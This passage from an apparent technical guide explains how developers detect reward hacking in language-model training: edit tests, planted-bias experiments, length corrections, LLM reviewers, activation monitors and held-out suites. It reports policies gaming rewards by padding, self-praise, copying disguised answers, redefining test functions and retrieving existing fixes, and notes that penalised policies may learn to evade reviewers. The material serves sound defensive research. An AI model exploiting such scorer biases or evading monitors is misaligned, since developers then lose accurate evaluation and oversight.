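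High enrichment does not prove that the scorer rewards the pattern itself. Answers that cite sources may score well because careful answers tend to cite sources, even if the citations themselves add nothing to the score. To find out whether the pattern itself affects the score, developers have to change it and keep everything else the same.

### Editing the pattern in and out

The developers take perhaps 200 outputs that contain the pattern, remove only the pattern, and score them again. They also add the pattern to 200 outputs that lack it. The average change in score shows how much the pattern raises the score. Each output is compared with its own edited version, so differences between easy and hard prompts cancel out. If the individual changes have a standard deviation of 1 point, 200 pairs give a standard error of 0.07, which makes an effect of 0.4 points easy to detect.

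Testing both the addition and the removal of the boast guards against side effects, since a deletion may leave an answer that stops abruptly. It also helps to remove a different sentence of the same length as a control. If the score drops just as much, the scorer is responding to length or to the damage from the edit rather than to the boast.

The bonus also shows how much of the reward curve the exploit can explain:

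contribution to the reward ≈ rise in the pattern's share × bonus

In the example, the share rose by 8 percentage points and the bonus is 0.4, so the pattern added about 0.03 to the average reward. If the reward rose by 0.5 over the same period, the developers have found a real exploit that accounts for about 6% of the gain, and they should keep looking.

All this assumes that the edit leaves quality unchanged. Deleting a boast plainly does, but turning an essay into bullet points may destroy the argument. Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, add two safeguards: a check on every edit and a second kind of edit for comparison. For each output they make five variants that change only the formatting, for instance by removing headers, and keep the length within 5%. They make another five that paraphrase the text or extract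 its key points but keep the layout. The average fall in score under each kind of edit gives Δformat and Δcontent, which they combine into one number:

G = Δformat / (Δformat + Δcontent)

If G is above a threshold of about 0.6, the test flags the output as one whose score depends too heavily on formatting.

Two models check the edits automatically. One measures how similar the two versions are in meaning, and the other tests whether each version implies the other. About 94% of the format edits passed. Among those that failed, the false alarm rate was 18.3%, compared with 6.2% normally, so the check is worth running.

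The ratio, G, is less convincing. It is supposed to lie between 0 and 1, but in Akter and colleagues' own example of an exploit, Δformat is 0.31 and Δcontent is −0.12, which makes G about 1.6. Reporting the two changes separately is safer. The content edits also have to preserve meaning, so they reveal little about whether the judge's scores depend on good content. Deleting a key fact or inserting an error would test that more directly.

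The researchers tried the method on language models they had trained against fixed judges, with 1,200 human-labelled examples. Combined with two other detectors, it found roughly three-quarters of the real cases, and roughly three-quarters of its flags were correct, though the exact figures differ between the paper's tables. The researchers also report good results on video games and simulated robots, but these don't support the edit test, because Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, had already reported identical figures for six statistical detectors that edit nothing.

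A format edit can only expose an exploit that depends on format. On its own, the stress test found 76% of such cases but only 14% of confident fabrications, 12% of answers that flattered the user, and 18% of invented citations. Turning bullet points into a paragraph leaves a false claim intact, so a judge that scored the claim highly before will do so again. Tracking how well the judge's scores agreed with human ratings caught about 70% of these other exploits, but it requires collecting human ratings.

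### A test with planted biases

Researchers can check such measurements only in a run whose bias they know. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* describes a test environment, CHERRL, for producing such runs. It has two judges, both of which use the model Qwen3.5-27B. The clean judge scores each output from 0 to 1 against the task's rubric. The other judge looks only for one chosen feature, and returns 1 if it finds the feature and 0 if not. The policy trains on the combined score:

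training score = clean score + α × feature bonus

The main runs used α = 0.5. The policy was Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and the researchers trained it on two datasets: VerInstruct, which tests whether a model follows detailed instructions, and HealthBench, which contains medical questions. They planted four biases, one at a time:

- lexical, which rewards particular words or phrases, such as closing with "feel free"
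- tone, which rewards warm closing phrases
- self-praise, which rewards an answer for commending itself
- format, which rewards the rigid three-part layout

This gave eight settings, and reward hacking appeared in six. In those runs, the training score kept climbing after a certain step while the clean score fell or levelled off. In the other two settings, tone bias on VerInstruct and format bias on HealthBench, the policy did not learn to exploit the bias before training ended. The researchers suspect that it produced those patterns too rarely for the bonus to reinforce them.

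They followed each run with two measurements. The reward gap is

G(t) = average of (training score − clean score) over all outputs at step t

(It is unrelated to the stress test's G.) The gap equals α times the share of outputs that earn the bonus, so with α = 0.5, a gap of 0.10 means that 20% of outputs earn it. The clean judge's mistakes cancel out of the gap because they appear in both scores, but the claim that quality fell does depend on that judge. Two of the researchers graded outputs from 24 training steps by hand, and their scores differed from the judge's by 0.095 on average.

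The other measurement is shortcut prevalence:

M(t) = percentage of high-scoring outputs at step t that contain the pattern

A separate set of text rules identifies the pattern, and an output counts as high-scoring if its training score is at least 0.99. An output with the bonus needs a clean score of only 0.49 to reach that threshold, while one without it needs 0.99. M(t) will therefore usually be well above the pattern's share of all outputs, so it is sensitive to the exploit but a poor estimate of how common the exploit is.

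The researchers define onset as the first step at which both measurements, smoothed over five steps, are above their thresholds. Any single threshold would be arbitrary, so they tried twelve combinations, using gaps of 0.08, 0.10 and 0.12 with prevalences of 15%, 20%, 25% and 30%. The official onset is the step that the most combinations produce, with ties going to the earlier step. The earliest and latest candidates give a range. Requiring both measurements is sensible for ordinary runs too, since a pattern can spread without increasing reward, and a gap between two scorers can open for unrelated reasons.

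Onsets ranged from step 68 to step 478. To explain the spread, the researchers looked at the first 60 steps, before any hacking had begun, and calculated an odds ratio for each bias:

odds ratio = odds of the pattern among successful outputs / odds of the pattern among unsuccessful outputs

An output counts as successful if its clean score is above 0.5. If the pattern appears in 20% of successful outputs (odds of 0.25) and 30% of unsuccessful ones (odds of 0.43), the ratio is 0.58. The table gives the results and the policies' scores on separate tests after training. The VerInstruct runs use IFBench, a test of instruction following, as the in-domain test, and the other runs use HealthBench itself.

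| Training data and bias | Odds ratio | Onset (range) | In-domain test | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct, no bias | – | – | 33.3 | 8.5 |
| VerInstruct, lexical | 1.09 | 116 (115–161) | 27.3 | 9.5 |
| VerInstruct, format | 0.86 | 301 (301–443) | 27.3 | 7.0 |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 0.53 | 478 (478–492) | 23.7 | 10.5 |
| HealthBench, no bias | – | – | 47.4 | 10.6 |
| HealthBench, tone | 1.02 | 68 (68–79) | 43.2 | 10.7 |
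| HealthBench, lexical | 0.91 | 91 (91–95) | 44.4 | 10.5 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 0.57 | 460 (460–466) | 36.1 | 8.5 |

Within each dataset, the policy exploited biases earlier when their odds ratios were higher. The proposed explanation is that training reinforces patterns that often accompany good answers and suppresses those that mostly accompany poor ones, so the policy takes longer to find the bonus for a suppressed pattern.

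The two self-praise runs fit this well, but the finer ranking is less reliable. The researchers repeated two of the settings with α at 0.3 and 1.0. At both values, the format bias on VerInstruct had a higher odds ratio than the lexical bias on HealthBench, but its onset came nearly 200 steps later. There were only six runs, and the comparison mixes two datasets. Still, developers who stopped checking the self-praise runs at step 400 would have found nothing wrong, because the onsets came later.

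Exploits also spread at different speeds. The lexical bias on HealthBench went from 20% to 60% prevalence in 18 steps, so a check every 100 steps could have missed the whole transition. The format bias took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30%, whatever the value of α. The layout seems to be hard for Qwen3-4B to produce. When the researchers asked for each pattern directly, the model produced the layout 66% of the time and the other patterns at least 95% of the time.

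To find an onset in an ordinary run, developers can measure prevalence at ten or so widely spaced checkpoints, locate the interval in which it rises, and then measure every saved checkpoint within it. Convincing evidence includes a period when the pattern was rare, a sharp rise, and a later period in which it persists and still earns reward. (The researchers also built a language-model agent that searches training logs in much this way.)

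All six hacked policies did worse on the in-domain test than the policy trained without a planted bias. Self-praise lowered scores the most, and both self-praise policies scored below the untrained Qwen3-4B, which got 31.7 on IFBench and 42.8 on HealthBench. The tone and lexical policies on HealthBench finished slightly above their starting point, but improved less than they would have with a clean judge.

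Scores on Arena-Hard, a general test in which a language model compares pairs of answers, showed no consistent drop. The self-praise policy from VerInstruct scored higher than the clean one. The researchers suspect that the Arena-Hard judge favors some of the same features that the policies had learned to produce, although differences of a point or two may also be chance. A held-out test can miss an exploit if it shares the reward's bias.

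### How much of a gain comes from length

Length needs a slightly different treatment because every output has one. Developers can sort outputs into short and long and ask how much of the reward gain comes from better answers of each kind, and how much from writing more long ones. Suppose a run produces these figures:

| | Score before | Score after | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
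| Short answers | 1.0 | 1.1 | 70% | 20% |
| Long answers | 2.0 | 2.1 | 30% | 80% |
| All answers | 1.3 | 1.9 | 100% | 100% |

The mean rises by 0.60, even though neither kind of answer improved by more than 0.1. Two sums, each taken over the length groups, split the rise:

gain at equal length = sum of (share after) × (score after − score before)

gain from the shift = sum of (share after − share before) × (score before)

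The first is 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.10. The second is −0.5 × 1.0 + 0.5 × 2.0 = 0.50. Five-sixths of the apparent improvement comes from the shift towards longer answers.

The same sums work with more groups. If short and long answers improve by different amounts, the split depends slightly on whether the first sum uses the shares from before or after training, and averaging the two results is a reasonable compromise. Each group needs a fair number of outputs from both periods, so the comparison isn't possible if every answer is now longer than any answer was before.

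Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, did this calculation on early open models. They trained Llama-7B with reward models on three datasets and grouped the outputs by length in 20-token bins. On WebGPT, which contains general questions, average length rose from 100 to 230 tokens, and only 2% of the reward gain remained when they compared answers of similar length. On dialogues 27% remained, and on technical questions, where answers were already close to the length limit, 53% did. On two of the datasets the old and new lengths barely overlapped, so they repeated the runs with a stronger KL penalty. Length still mattered a great deal, with 15% of the gain remaining on WebGPT, 19% on the dialogues and 57% on the technical questions.

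They then dropped the reward model and rewarded the policy only for approaching a target length. Language-model judges preferred the resulting WebGPT answers to the starting model's 56% of the time, nearly matching the 58% for ordinary training. On the other two datasets, the length-only reward did as well as the reward model or a point better. The judges' own preference for long answers, if they had one, can't fully explain these results. On WebGPT, picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave longer text than the length-only policy wrote, but won only 48% of the time. Training on length must therefore have changed the answers in some other way too.

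The bias came largely from the reward models. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the WebGPT training data so that longer answers did not win more often, the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, hardly better than guessing. The model trained on the original data seems to have learned mostly to prefer longer answers. These were small models with small datasets, so the percentages are of little use for judging a current system, but the method of splitting the gain still works.

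### Length-controlled win rates

Sorting by length is awkward when the measure is a win rate (how often a judge prefers the new model's answer to a reference model's), because each comparison involves two lengths. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) uses a regression to estimate what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long.

They applied it to AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions on which GPT-4 Turbo served as both the judge and the reference model. The regression predicts the judge's preference from three terms:

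P(new model wins) = σ( model term + φ × tanh(d/s) + instruction term )

Here σ is the logistic function, d is the new answer's length minus the reference answer's length, and s is the standard deviation of that difference. The function tanh flattens out towards 1 and −1, so each further increase in length matters less. The coefficient φ measures how strongly length affects the judge's verdicts on this model. The instruction term accounts for some instructions being harder than others for the reference model. After fitting the regression, the researchers set the length term to zero and average the predicted probabilities over all instructions.

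For example, suppose the model term is −0.4, φ is 1, and the new model's answers are typically one standard deviation longer than the reference's. Ignoring the instruction term, the length term adds tanh(1) = 0.76, so the total is 0.36 and the new model wins 59% of the time. Without the length term, the total is −0.4 and the win rate is 40%, so the new model is worse than the reference at equal length.

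A correction like this can itself be exploited. A developer could shorten answers on exactly those instructions that the model handles badly. The regression would then attribute the losses to length, and the correction would remove them. Dubois and colleagues counter this with a mild penalty on large values of φ, so that the regression attributes poor results to the model first and only what remains unexplained to length.

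To test the correction, they asked the same models for more or less detail. GPT-4 Turbo's raw win rate against its own normal answers was 22.9% when it was told to be concise and 64.3% when it was told to "Answer with as much detail as possible". After correction, the rates were 41.9% and 51.6%. The correction also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote on pairs of anonymous answers, from 0.94 to 0.98 over 38 models, though this increase narrowly missed statistical significance at the usual 5% level. Arena voters may like long answers too, so agreement with them is only partial evidence that the corrected ranking reflects quality.

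Developers can use the same regression on a training run by making the baseline checkpoint the reference model. The length difference has to vary somewhat, because if the new answers are always longer by about the same amount, the length term is nearly constant and the regression can't separate it from the model term.

### Why removing length is not enough

Once developers know that length earns undeserved reward, the obvious remedy is to penalise length in training. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, using direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy on human comparisons without a separate reward model. They trained Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, and measured quality by GPT-4's preferences.

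They added a length penalty to the training of the 2.8-billion-parameter model. Quality still rose and then fell as the policy moved further from its starting point, and the penalty may have made the decline worse. The penalty improved the length-corrected win rate, but at small KL divergences the penalised model did worse than the ordinary one.

Rafailov and colleagues conclude that length is only one of the features a policy can exploit. They also measured how much of the change in a policy's output probabilities could be explained by length alone, and found that length explained more in smaller models and when the KL divergence had to stay small. They hypothesize that a policy with limited capacity relies on the simplest features that predict preference, and length is one of the simplest. On this view, a policy penalized for length can still exploit the next easiest feature. Developers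 should therefore search for exploits again after every fix, because the length-corrected score may improve while the true score does not.

After length, formatting is the most obvious exploit to check. Akter and colleagues found that converting paragraphs to bullet points and adding headers raised the judges' scores by 0.23 on average, while paraphrasing lowered them by 0.08. They also saw policies write answers 40% longer with no more information, and add hedges such as "It's worth noting". They measured detection with the F1 score, which combines the share of cases found with the share of flags that are correct. A detector that used only length scored 0.53, compared with 0.73 for the full system.

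When the researchers warned the judge about such tricks in its prompt, the share of outputs exploiting it fell from 19.2% to 12.4%. Their judges were GPT-4 and Llama-3-70B, which are old by now, and a newer judge may have weaker or different formatting biases. Developers can check by running the edit test on their own judge. The damage that format bias did in CHERRL suggests that the test is worth running.

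### When longer answers really are better

A longer answer is often a better one, which limits what all these corrections can measure. A proof needs its steps, and a medical answer that lists the warning signs is more useful than one that leaves them out. Singhal and colleagues concede that length may be a legitimate thing to optimise, since longer answers can be more informative. In the worked example, 0.50 of the gain came from the shift to longer answers, but the calculation doesn't show how much of that 0.50 reflects better answers. A length-controlled win rate has the same limitation, because it removes credit for useful detail along with credit for padding.

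Someone has to judge whether the extra text is useful. Developers can sample prompts where the policy has switched from short to long answers, cut each long answer to the length of the old one, and ask graders who don't know the scores whether anything useful is gone. Suppose the graders judge the long answers to be worth 0.6 more than the short ones on the reward's scale, while the scorer gives them 1.0 more. The share of long answers rose by 0.5, so the switch raised the average score by 0.5 × 1.0 = 0.50. Of that increase, 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 reflects better answers, and the other 0.20 is bias.

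The graders should look at the new long answers, not those from the baseline checkpoint. Before training, the model may have written at length mostly when a question called for it. If it now writes at length about everything, grading the old long answers will overstate how useful the new ones are.

Developers can still use the baseline checkpoint for an easy comparison. They can prompt it for more detail, as Dubois and colleagues did with their models, and measure how much of the reward gain appears without any training. If a one-line instruction produces most of the gain, the run has mostly taught the policy to write longer answers. Developers may want longer answers, but they could have gotten them by changing the prompt instead of training.

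## Using language models to review outputs at scale

A language model reviewer can check every output of a run for reward hacking and send the suspicious ones to people. Reviewers are cheap to run and fairly accurate, but they raise many false alarms because most outputs are clean. They also miss exploits that look harmless in any single output.

### What the reviewer reads and answers

The reviewer needs the task, the full output, and a sentence or two about what the designers wanted if the prompt doesn't make that clear. If the policy uses tools, the reviewer also needs every command and its result, because an answer obtained by cheating can be identical to an honest one. For example, Cursor, which sells a coding assistant, built an agent to audit transcripts from the benchmark SWE-bench Pro. The agent found that in 63% of the problems Claude Opus 4.8 solved, the model had retrieved an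 existing fix instead of working one out.

When Cursor sealed the code's version history and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. If the audit was right, the model could still solve most of the problems whose answers it had looked up. Developers can therefore use a flag to identify how the model got its answer, but not to determine whether it could have solved the problem without looking the answer up.

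*RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tested six models as reviewers with the same prompt. The prompt describes reward hacking, gives examples such as tampering with tests, and asks for some reasoning followed by the probability, from 0 to 100, that "the user would want you to flag this as a potential reward hack". A probability is more useful than a yes or no because developers can choose the threshold afterwards. Having the reviewer quote the passage that contains the exploit also helps a person check the flag quickly. For code, the prompt should tell the reviewer to judge what the code does and ignore the comments, which may describe a check that the code never performs.

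Quan and colleagues flagged every output with a score of at least 50. At that threshold, GPT-5 Nano wrongly flagged 35% of clean outputs, while the other models flagged between 2% and 9%, so each reviewer needs its own threshold. A better method is to run the reviewer on outputs from the baseline checkpoint and choose a threshold that flags as many as people have time to read, say 1% of them. Someone should read those flagged outputs too, because the baseline may already contain a few exploits.

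A higher threshold won't always help. The better reviewers scored most clean outputs near 0 and most hacks near 100, so their scores were probably extreme for many of their mistakes too. Reducing those mistakes takes a better prompt or a better model.

### How accurate reviewers are

RH-Detect puts eleven public datasets into a common format. The reviewer tests used 5,021 items from six of them. Each item consists of a task and one model's response, and slightly more than half are hacks. The main measure is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen hack gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean output, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

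| Reviewer | AUROC | Clean outputs flagged | Accuracy, multi-turn tool use | Accuracy, other items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 0.962 | 3.5% | 80.2% | 96.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.960 | 2.2% | 82.5% | 95.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.960 | 9.4% | – | – |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.936 | 6.4% | 81.2% | 91.9% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.890 | 6.2% | 76.2% | 88.3% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.817 | 35.3% | 83.0% | 73.6% |

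The figures for Grok leave out one dataset because the model disappeared from the public interface before the tests finished. Most of the models tested are small and cheap, and running one of them over the whole set cost less than $5.

The four strongest reviewers with full coverage were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on the two datasets of long tool-use transcripts. Most of the loss came from missed hacks, since the share they caught fell by 25 to 28 points. Quan and colleagues warn that tool use may not be the cause, because these datasets also differ from the rest in tasks, length and kinds of hack. GPT-5 Nano did better on them. Still, developers of coding agents need to review long tool-use transcripts, so they should expect results closer to 80% than to 96%.

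Accuracy also varied with the kind of hack. The same four reviewers were at least 98% accurate at judging whether a policy had rewritten the code that checks its answers. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) similarly found that a judge is highly effective in unambiguous cases. The four reviewers were only 54% to 72% accurate on interference with the test environment, such as changing a timeout, though there were at most 43 examples.

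All these numbers may overstate how well the reviewers detect hacks. In four of the six datasets, every hack came from a model that researchers had prompted to produce one, and exploits that develop during training may be less obvious.

Quan and colleagues got mixed results when they removed the policy's reasoning from the transcripts given to reviewer models. The AUROC of Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, rose from 0.779 to 0.849. On a subset of 800 items, Qwen 3.5 Flash fell from 0.977 to 0.950, and GPT-5 Nano stayed at 0.816. Perhaps the reasoning distracts a weak reviewer but helps a stronger one. Reviewers that saw only the reasoning did poorly, with AUROCs between 0.59 and 0.66. Developers can easily test transcripts with and without the reasoning on a few hundred of their own labelled outputs.

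Developers can have one model pick out suspicious excerpts from long transcripts and another judge them. With Qwen 3.5 Flash in both roles, the AUROC was 0.958, close to its score on full transcripts. When GPT-5 Nano chose the excerpts, the AUROC dropped to 0.879, because the reviewer can't judge evidence that the excerpts leave out.

Training a reviewer on known hacks may also make it worse at detecting new kinds of exploit. Quan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on five of the six datasets and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each dataset. The AUROC rose on five of the held-out datasets but fell by 0.14 on the other, and the model became much more confident in some of its mistakes.

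### Why most flags can be wrong

Half of the benchmark items are hacks, but the share in a real run may be tiny. Suppose 1% of 10,000 outputs are hacks, and the reviewer catches 90% of hacks and wrongly flags 3.5% of clean outputs. It flags 90 of the 100 hacks and about 347 of the 9,900 clean outputs, so only about one in five of the 437 flagged outputs are hacks.

The 3.5% is the measured rate for Qwen 3.5 Flash, and the 90% is a round number close to what its overall accuracy implies. The 10,000 outputs and the 1% are illustrative. In general, if p is the share of hacks, h the hit rate and f the false-alarm rate,

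share of flags that are right = p·h / (p·h + (1 − p)·f)

With h = 90% and f = 3.5%, this gives:

| Share of outputs that are hacks | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 96% |
| 10% | 74% |
| 1% | 21% |
| 0.1% | 2.5% |

AUROC doesn't depend on the share of outputs that are hacks, so a reviewer with an excellent AUROC can still produce mostly false alarms when hacks are rare. On the tool-use datasets, the published figures imply that Qwen 3.5 Flash caught about 70% of hacks and flagged about 10% of clean outputs. If 1% of outputs are hacks, only about one in fifteen flagged outputs would be a hack.

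Developers can improve these odds by reviewing groups of outputs in which hacks are more common. In the earlier example, where an exploit appears in 1% of all outputs but 20% of the highest-scoring slice, about 87% of the flags from that slice would be correct. A second reviewer can also recheck the flags. If it had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, it would keep 81 of the 90 real hacks and only 12 of the 347 false alarms. Two language models will often misjudge the same outputs, though, so the real improvement will be smaller.

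The total number of flags can help detect hacking even when most of them are wrong. With these error rates, the reviewer would flag 3.5% of outputs from a policy that never hacks and 4.4% from one that hacks 1% of the time. With 10,000 outputs from each, that gap is about three times its standard error. Developers should therefore run the same reviewer on the baseline checkpoint and check whether the flag rate has risen. A rise could also mean that the policy has adopted a new style that the reviewer mistakes for hacking, so developers should read the flagged outputs before concluding that it is hacking.

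### Checking the reviewer

People should read a random sample of the flagged outputs, mixed with some unflagged ones, without knowing which were flagged. They should label each flagged output as an exploit, an honest mistake or a false alarm. Recurring false alarms usually mean that the reviewing model's prompt should explain something, such as that the policy was allowed to edit a test file.

People also need to read some of the outputs that the reviewer passed. In the example, 9,563 outputs pass and 10 of them are hacks, so a random sample of 300 has only a 27% chance of including one. Random sampling is better at revealing a common exploit that the reviewer doesn't recognise at all. If 5% of the passed outputs contained one, a sample of 60 would have a 95% chance of including it. It makes sense to also read passed outputs with very high rewards, and some that scored just below the threshold.

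To measure how many hacks the reviewer catches, developers can mix known hacks into the outputs it reviews. These could come from an earlier run or from best-of-n sampling before training. If the reviewer flags 45 of 50 planted hacks, its true detection rate for hacks of that kind is probably between 79% and 96%. This result is only weak evidence of how well the reviewer catches new kinds of hack.

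### Comparing outputs with one another

Even a good reviewer is at a disadvantage if it reads one output at a time. In *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026) tested whether it helps to show the reviewer several at once. Their benchmark, TRACE, is one of the two tool-use datasets in RH-Detect. It contains 517 coding transcripts, which average 26 turns each, and 249 of them are clean. Claude Opus 4.5 generated the transcripts and three software engineers checked them.

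The best reviewer, GPT-5.2, had a detection rate of 45% when it read transcripts one at a time and 63% when it read them in groups. Deshpande and colleagues define this rate as a macro F1 score, the average of the F1 scores for hacks and for clean transcripts. A coin toss would score about 50%, so GPT-5.2 did very badly on single transcripts, and 63% is still not good. The gain from grouping is the more useful result. Reviewers also did better when more of the transcripts in a group were clean, presumably because the clean ones showed them what normal work looks like.

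Models had particular trouble with hacks that can be recognised only from what the code means in context. The human reviewers handled these hacks well, so reviewing them is a good use of people's time.

Groups of outputs for the same prompt are easy to form, because many training methods already draw several outputs per prompt. Late in a run, however, nearly all the outputs in a group may contain the same exploit, leaving the reviewer little to compare it with. Adding a few outputs from the baseline checkpoint would give the reviewer a basis for comparison.

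Comparing outputs over time can reveal more. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* tests this on the six hacked runs from CHERRL, the paper's environment with planted biases. An agent searches a training log containing the steps, prompts, outputs, scores and rubrics, without access to the clean scores or the planted bonus. It compares early and late checkpoints to find a possible exploit, writes code to count its occurrences, and then searches for the onset as described earlier.

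They compared this agent with Claude Code, a general coding agent, running on four models. They also tested a simpler reviewer that read three outputs at each of 16 evenly spaced steps, with no memory of earlier ones. They measured error as the distance between the reported and reference onsets, added up over the runs.

| Reviewer | Total error in steps | Runs missed |
|---|---|---|
| Detection agent, best version | 120 | 0 |
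| Detection agent, other version | 167 | 0 |
| General coding agents | 198–420 | 0 |
| One step at a time | 217, over three runs | 3 |
| One step at a time, with scores | 300, over three runs | 3 |

The best agent was off by 120 steps, but its result is better than that figure makes it look, because 82 of those steps come from the slow-spreading format bias, where its answer was still inside the reference range. The agent's procedure seems to matter as much as its model, since Claude Code was off by 198 steps when running on the same model. Each of the agent's runs used about 1.7 million tokens and cost about five cents.

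The simpler reviewer missed all three runs on medical questions, where the policy had learned to add friendly closings or praise its own answers. A medical answer that ends with "feel free to ask" is normal. Such endings become suspicious only when they have gone from rare to routine and the outputs that contain them score well, and a reviewer can't see this from a single output. Giving the simpler reviewer the scores did not help. In one of the runs where it did raise an alarm, the alarm came 146 steps before the onset, so the reviewer was probably reacting to something else.

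An agent can also compare the wrong checkpoints. In an early trial with another model, the agent looked mainly at the first and last checkpoints and reported an onset at step 631, where the exploit was already obvious. The exploit had begun to spread around step 116. General coding agents also reported onsets too early, in one case by 302 steps because the agent mistook longer answers for the exploit.

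All six runs contained an exploit, so the test can't measure how often the agent would flag a clean run. Each run also had only one planted bias, while ordinary judges have many. The agent's explanations were less reliable than its timing. In the run with a bonus for warm closing phrases, the best version of the agent was only seven steps off on the timing, but it described the exploit as padding with comments about the answer, so someone still has to read the outputs it cites.

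### Signals from inside the model

If developers have access to the policy's weights, they can also look for hacking in its internal activity. In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) fine-tuned two versions of each of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, one on ordinary instructions and the other on examples of reward hacking. They recorded the activations, the numbers a model computes internally for each token, and used a sparse autoencoder to express them as a small number of active features. They then trained a simple classifier on those features to distinguish the two versions. The suspicion score is the classifier's average score over all tokens in an output.

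The researchers tested the classifier on unseen model versions whose training data contained 5% to 90% hacking examples. Its F1 scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.95 when measured against GPT-4o's verdicts, an imperfect standard. Activations can give a warning before the model finishes its answer. But the classifier learned to recognise models fine-tuned on one dataset of hacks, so it may partly be detecting that dataset's style. It also needs training examples of hacking, which developers may not have for a new exploit.

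Reasoning effort is a signal that doesn't need such examples. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* starts from the idea that an exploit is usually easier than the task, so a policy that uses one could earn its reward long before its written reasoning ends. The researchers cut the reasoning off at several points, make the model answer immediately, and record the average reward at each point. An honest solution earns little reward until most of the reasoning is there, while an exploit earns a high reward almost from the start. The score is the area under the resulting curve, and the threshold is the model's average score before training.

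In one test, the correct answer to each mathematics problem appeared in the prompt, disguised as the problem's ID number. The policy learned to copy it while writing a plausible derivation. The effort score identified these answers with an F1 close to 1.0, compared with about 0.7 for a language model that read the reasoning. On a similar coding test, the effort score's F1 was about 0.6 and the language model's was less than 0.1. The language models used as reviewers were older Qwen2.5 models, so a newer one might close some of the gap.

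The method does not work when the policy writes no reasoning, which happened in one of the coding experiments. It could also flag real progress as cheating, since a policy that has improved at a kind of problem may reach the answer sooner. Low effort is therefore a reason to inspect an output, ideally by removing the suspected shortcut and checking whether the policy can still solve the problem.

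### Why the reviewer must stay out of the reward

Subtracting reward from every output a reviewer flags, or dropping those outputs from training, makes the reviewer part of the proxy reward. The policy can then get more reward either by giving up the exploit or by finding a version that the reviewer doesn't flag, and training reinforces whichever it happens to produce. The policy may even learn to conceal what it is doing from a reviewer that reads its reasoning.

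Suppose 9% of outputs contain exploits that the reviewer recognises and 1% contain exploits that it doesn't. After training with a penalty, those figures might be 0% and 15%. Reward hacking has become more common, but the reviewer now flags almost nothing. It would also flag almost nothing if the policy had become honest, so developers can no longer use the flag rate to distinguish the two cases.

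In a benchmark of training interventions, Qwen3-4B was trained on coding problems and could cheat by redefining the function that ran its tests. Penalizing outputs flagged by a language-model judge kept the cheating down, even though only about half of the judge's verdicts during training were correct. However, the model also learned less about coding. Dropping the flagged outputs instead worked less well, and two of three runs ended in reward hacking. Across the benchmark's detectors, accuracy fell by about 16 points between the start and end of the runs in which hacking took hold. In one of these runs, the outputs had become much longer, and the judge was worse at reviewing long outputs. There were too few runs to prove that the model was learning to evade detection, but anyone using the same judge to monitor those runs would have been misled.

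Developers may reasonably decide to use a penalty, but they then need another reviewer whose verdicts never affect training. That reviewer should preferably be built on a different model and given different evidence, and people should keep reading a sample of outputs themselves. The same rule applies to activations and reasoning effort. Choosing the checkpoint with the fewest flags also favours exploits that the reviewer misses, but much less strongly than training does, because there are only a few checkpoints to choose from.

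## Building an evaluation suite that training never touches

A held-out suite is a set of evaluations whose results influence neither the training nor any choice people make about it. Keeping the items out of the training data is not enough. Suppose developers save a checkpoint every 100 steps, run the same mathematics benchmark on each, and release the one with the best score. The benchmark never contributed to a weight update, but the developers used it to choose the model, so the model's score on it is probably too high. The same happens when developers use a benchmark to pick the learning rate, the training data or the strength of the KL penalty.

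*Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024), which describes a family of open chat models trained at the Allen Institute for AI, gives an unusually full record of such choices. During the last stage of training, the researchers evaluated the 8-billion-parameter model every 100 steps and kept the checkpoint that did best on two benchmarks: MATH, a collection of competition problems, and IFEval, which checks whether answers obey instructions such as a word limit. Neither benchmark is held out for that model, because both were used to select it, and the researchers rightly list both in their development suite, the evaluations they consulted while making choices.

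### Three levels of separation

A held-out evaluation can differ from training in its prompts, types of task, or scoring. The table shows the effect of each difference for a policy trained to summarise news articles.

| What is new | Example | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Articles from outside the training data | Memorised prompts and ordinary overfitting | Any exploit that works on every article |
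| Kinds of task | Summaries of meetings or court rulings | Skills too narrow to carry over | Exploits that work on every task, such as padding |
| Scoring method | A quiz that people take after reading only the summary | Exploits of the training scorer | Flaws that both scorers share |

New prompts are the easiest to arrange but the least useful against reward hacking, because exploits carry over to them.

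A new scoring method is the most useful, but it must share little of the training reward's bias. Suppose again that quality fell by 0.3 points and bias rose by 1.3, so the reward rose by 1.0. A different judge that shares half of the bias would show a change of −0.3 + 0.65 = 0.35, which still looks like progress. Its score would fall only if it shared less than 0.3/1.3, or about 23%, of the bias. Shared bias may also be why Arena-Hard missed the exploits in CHERRL.

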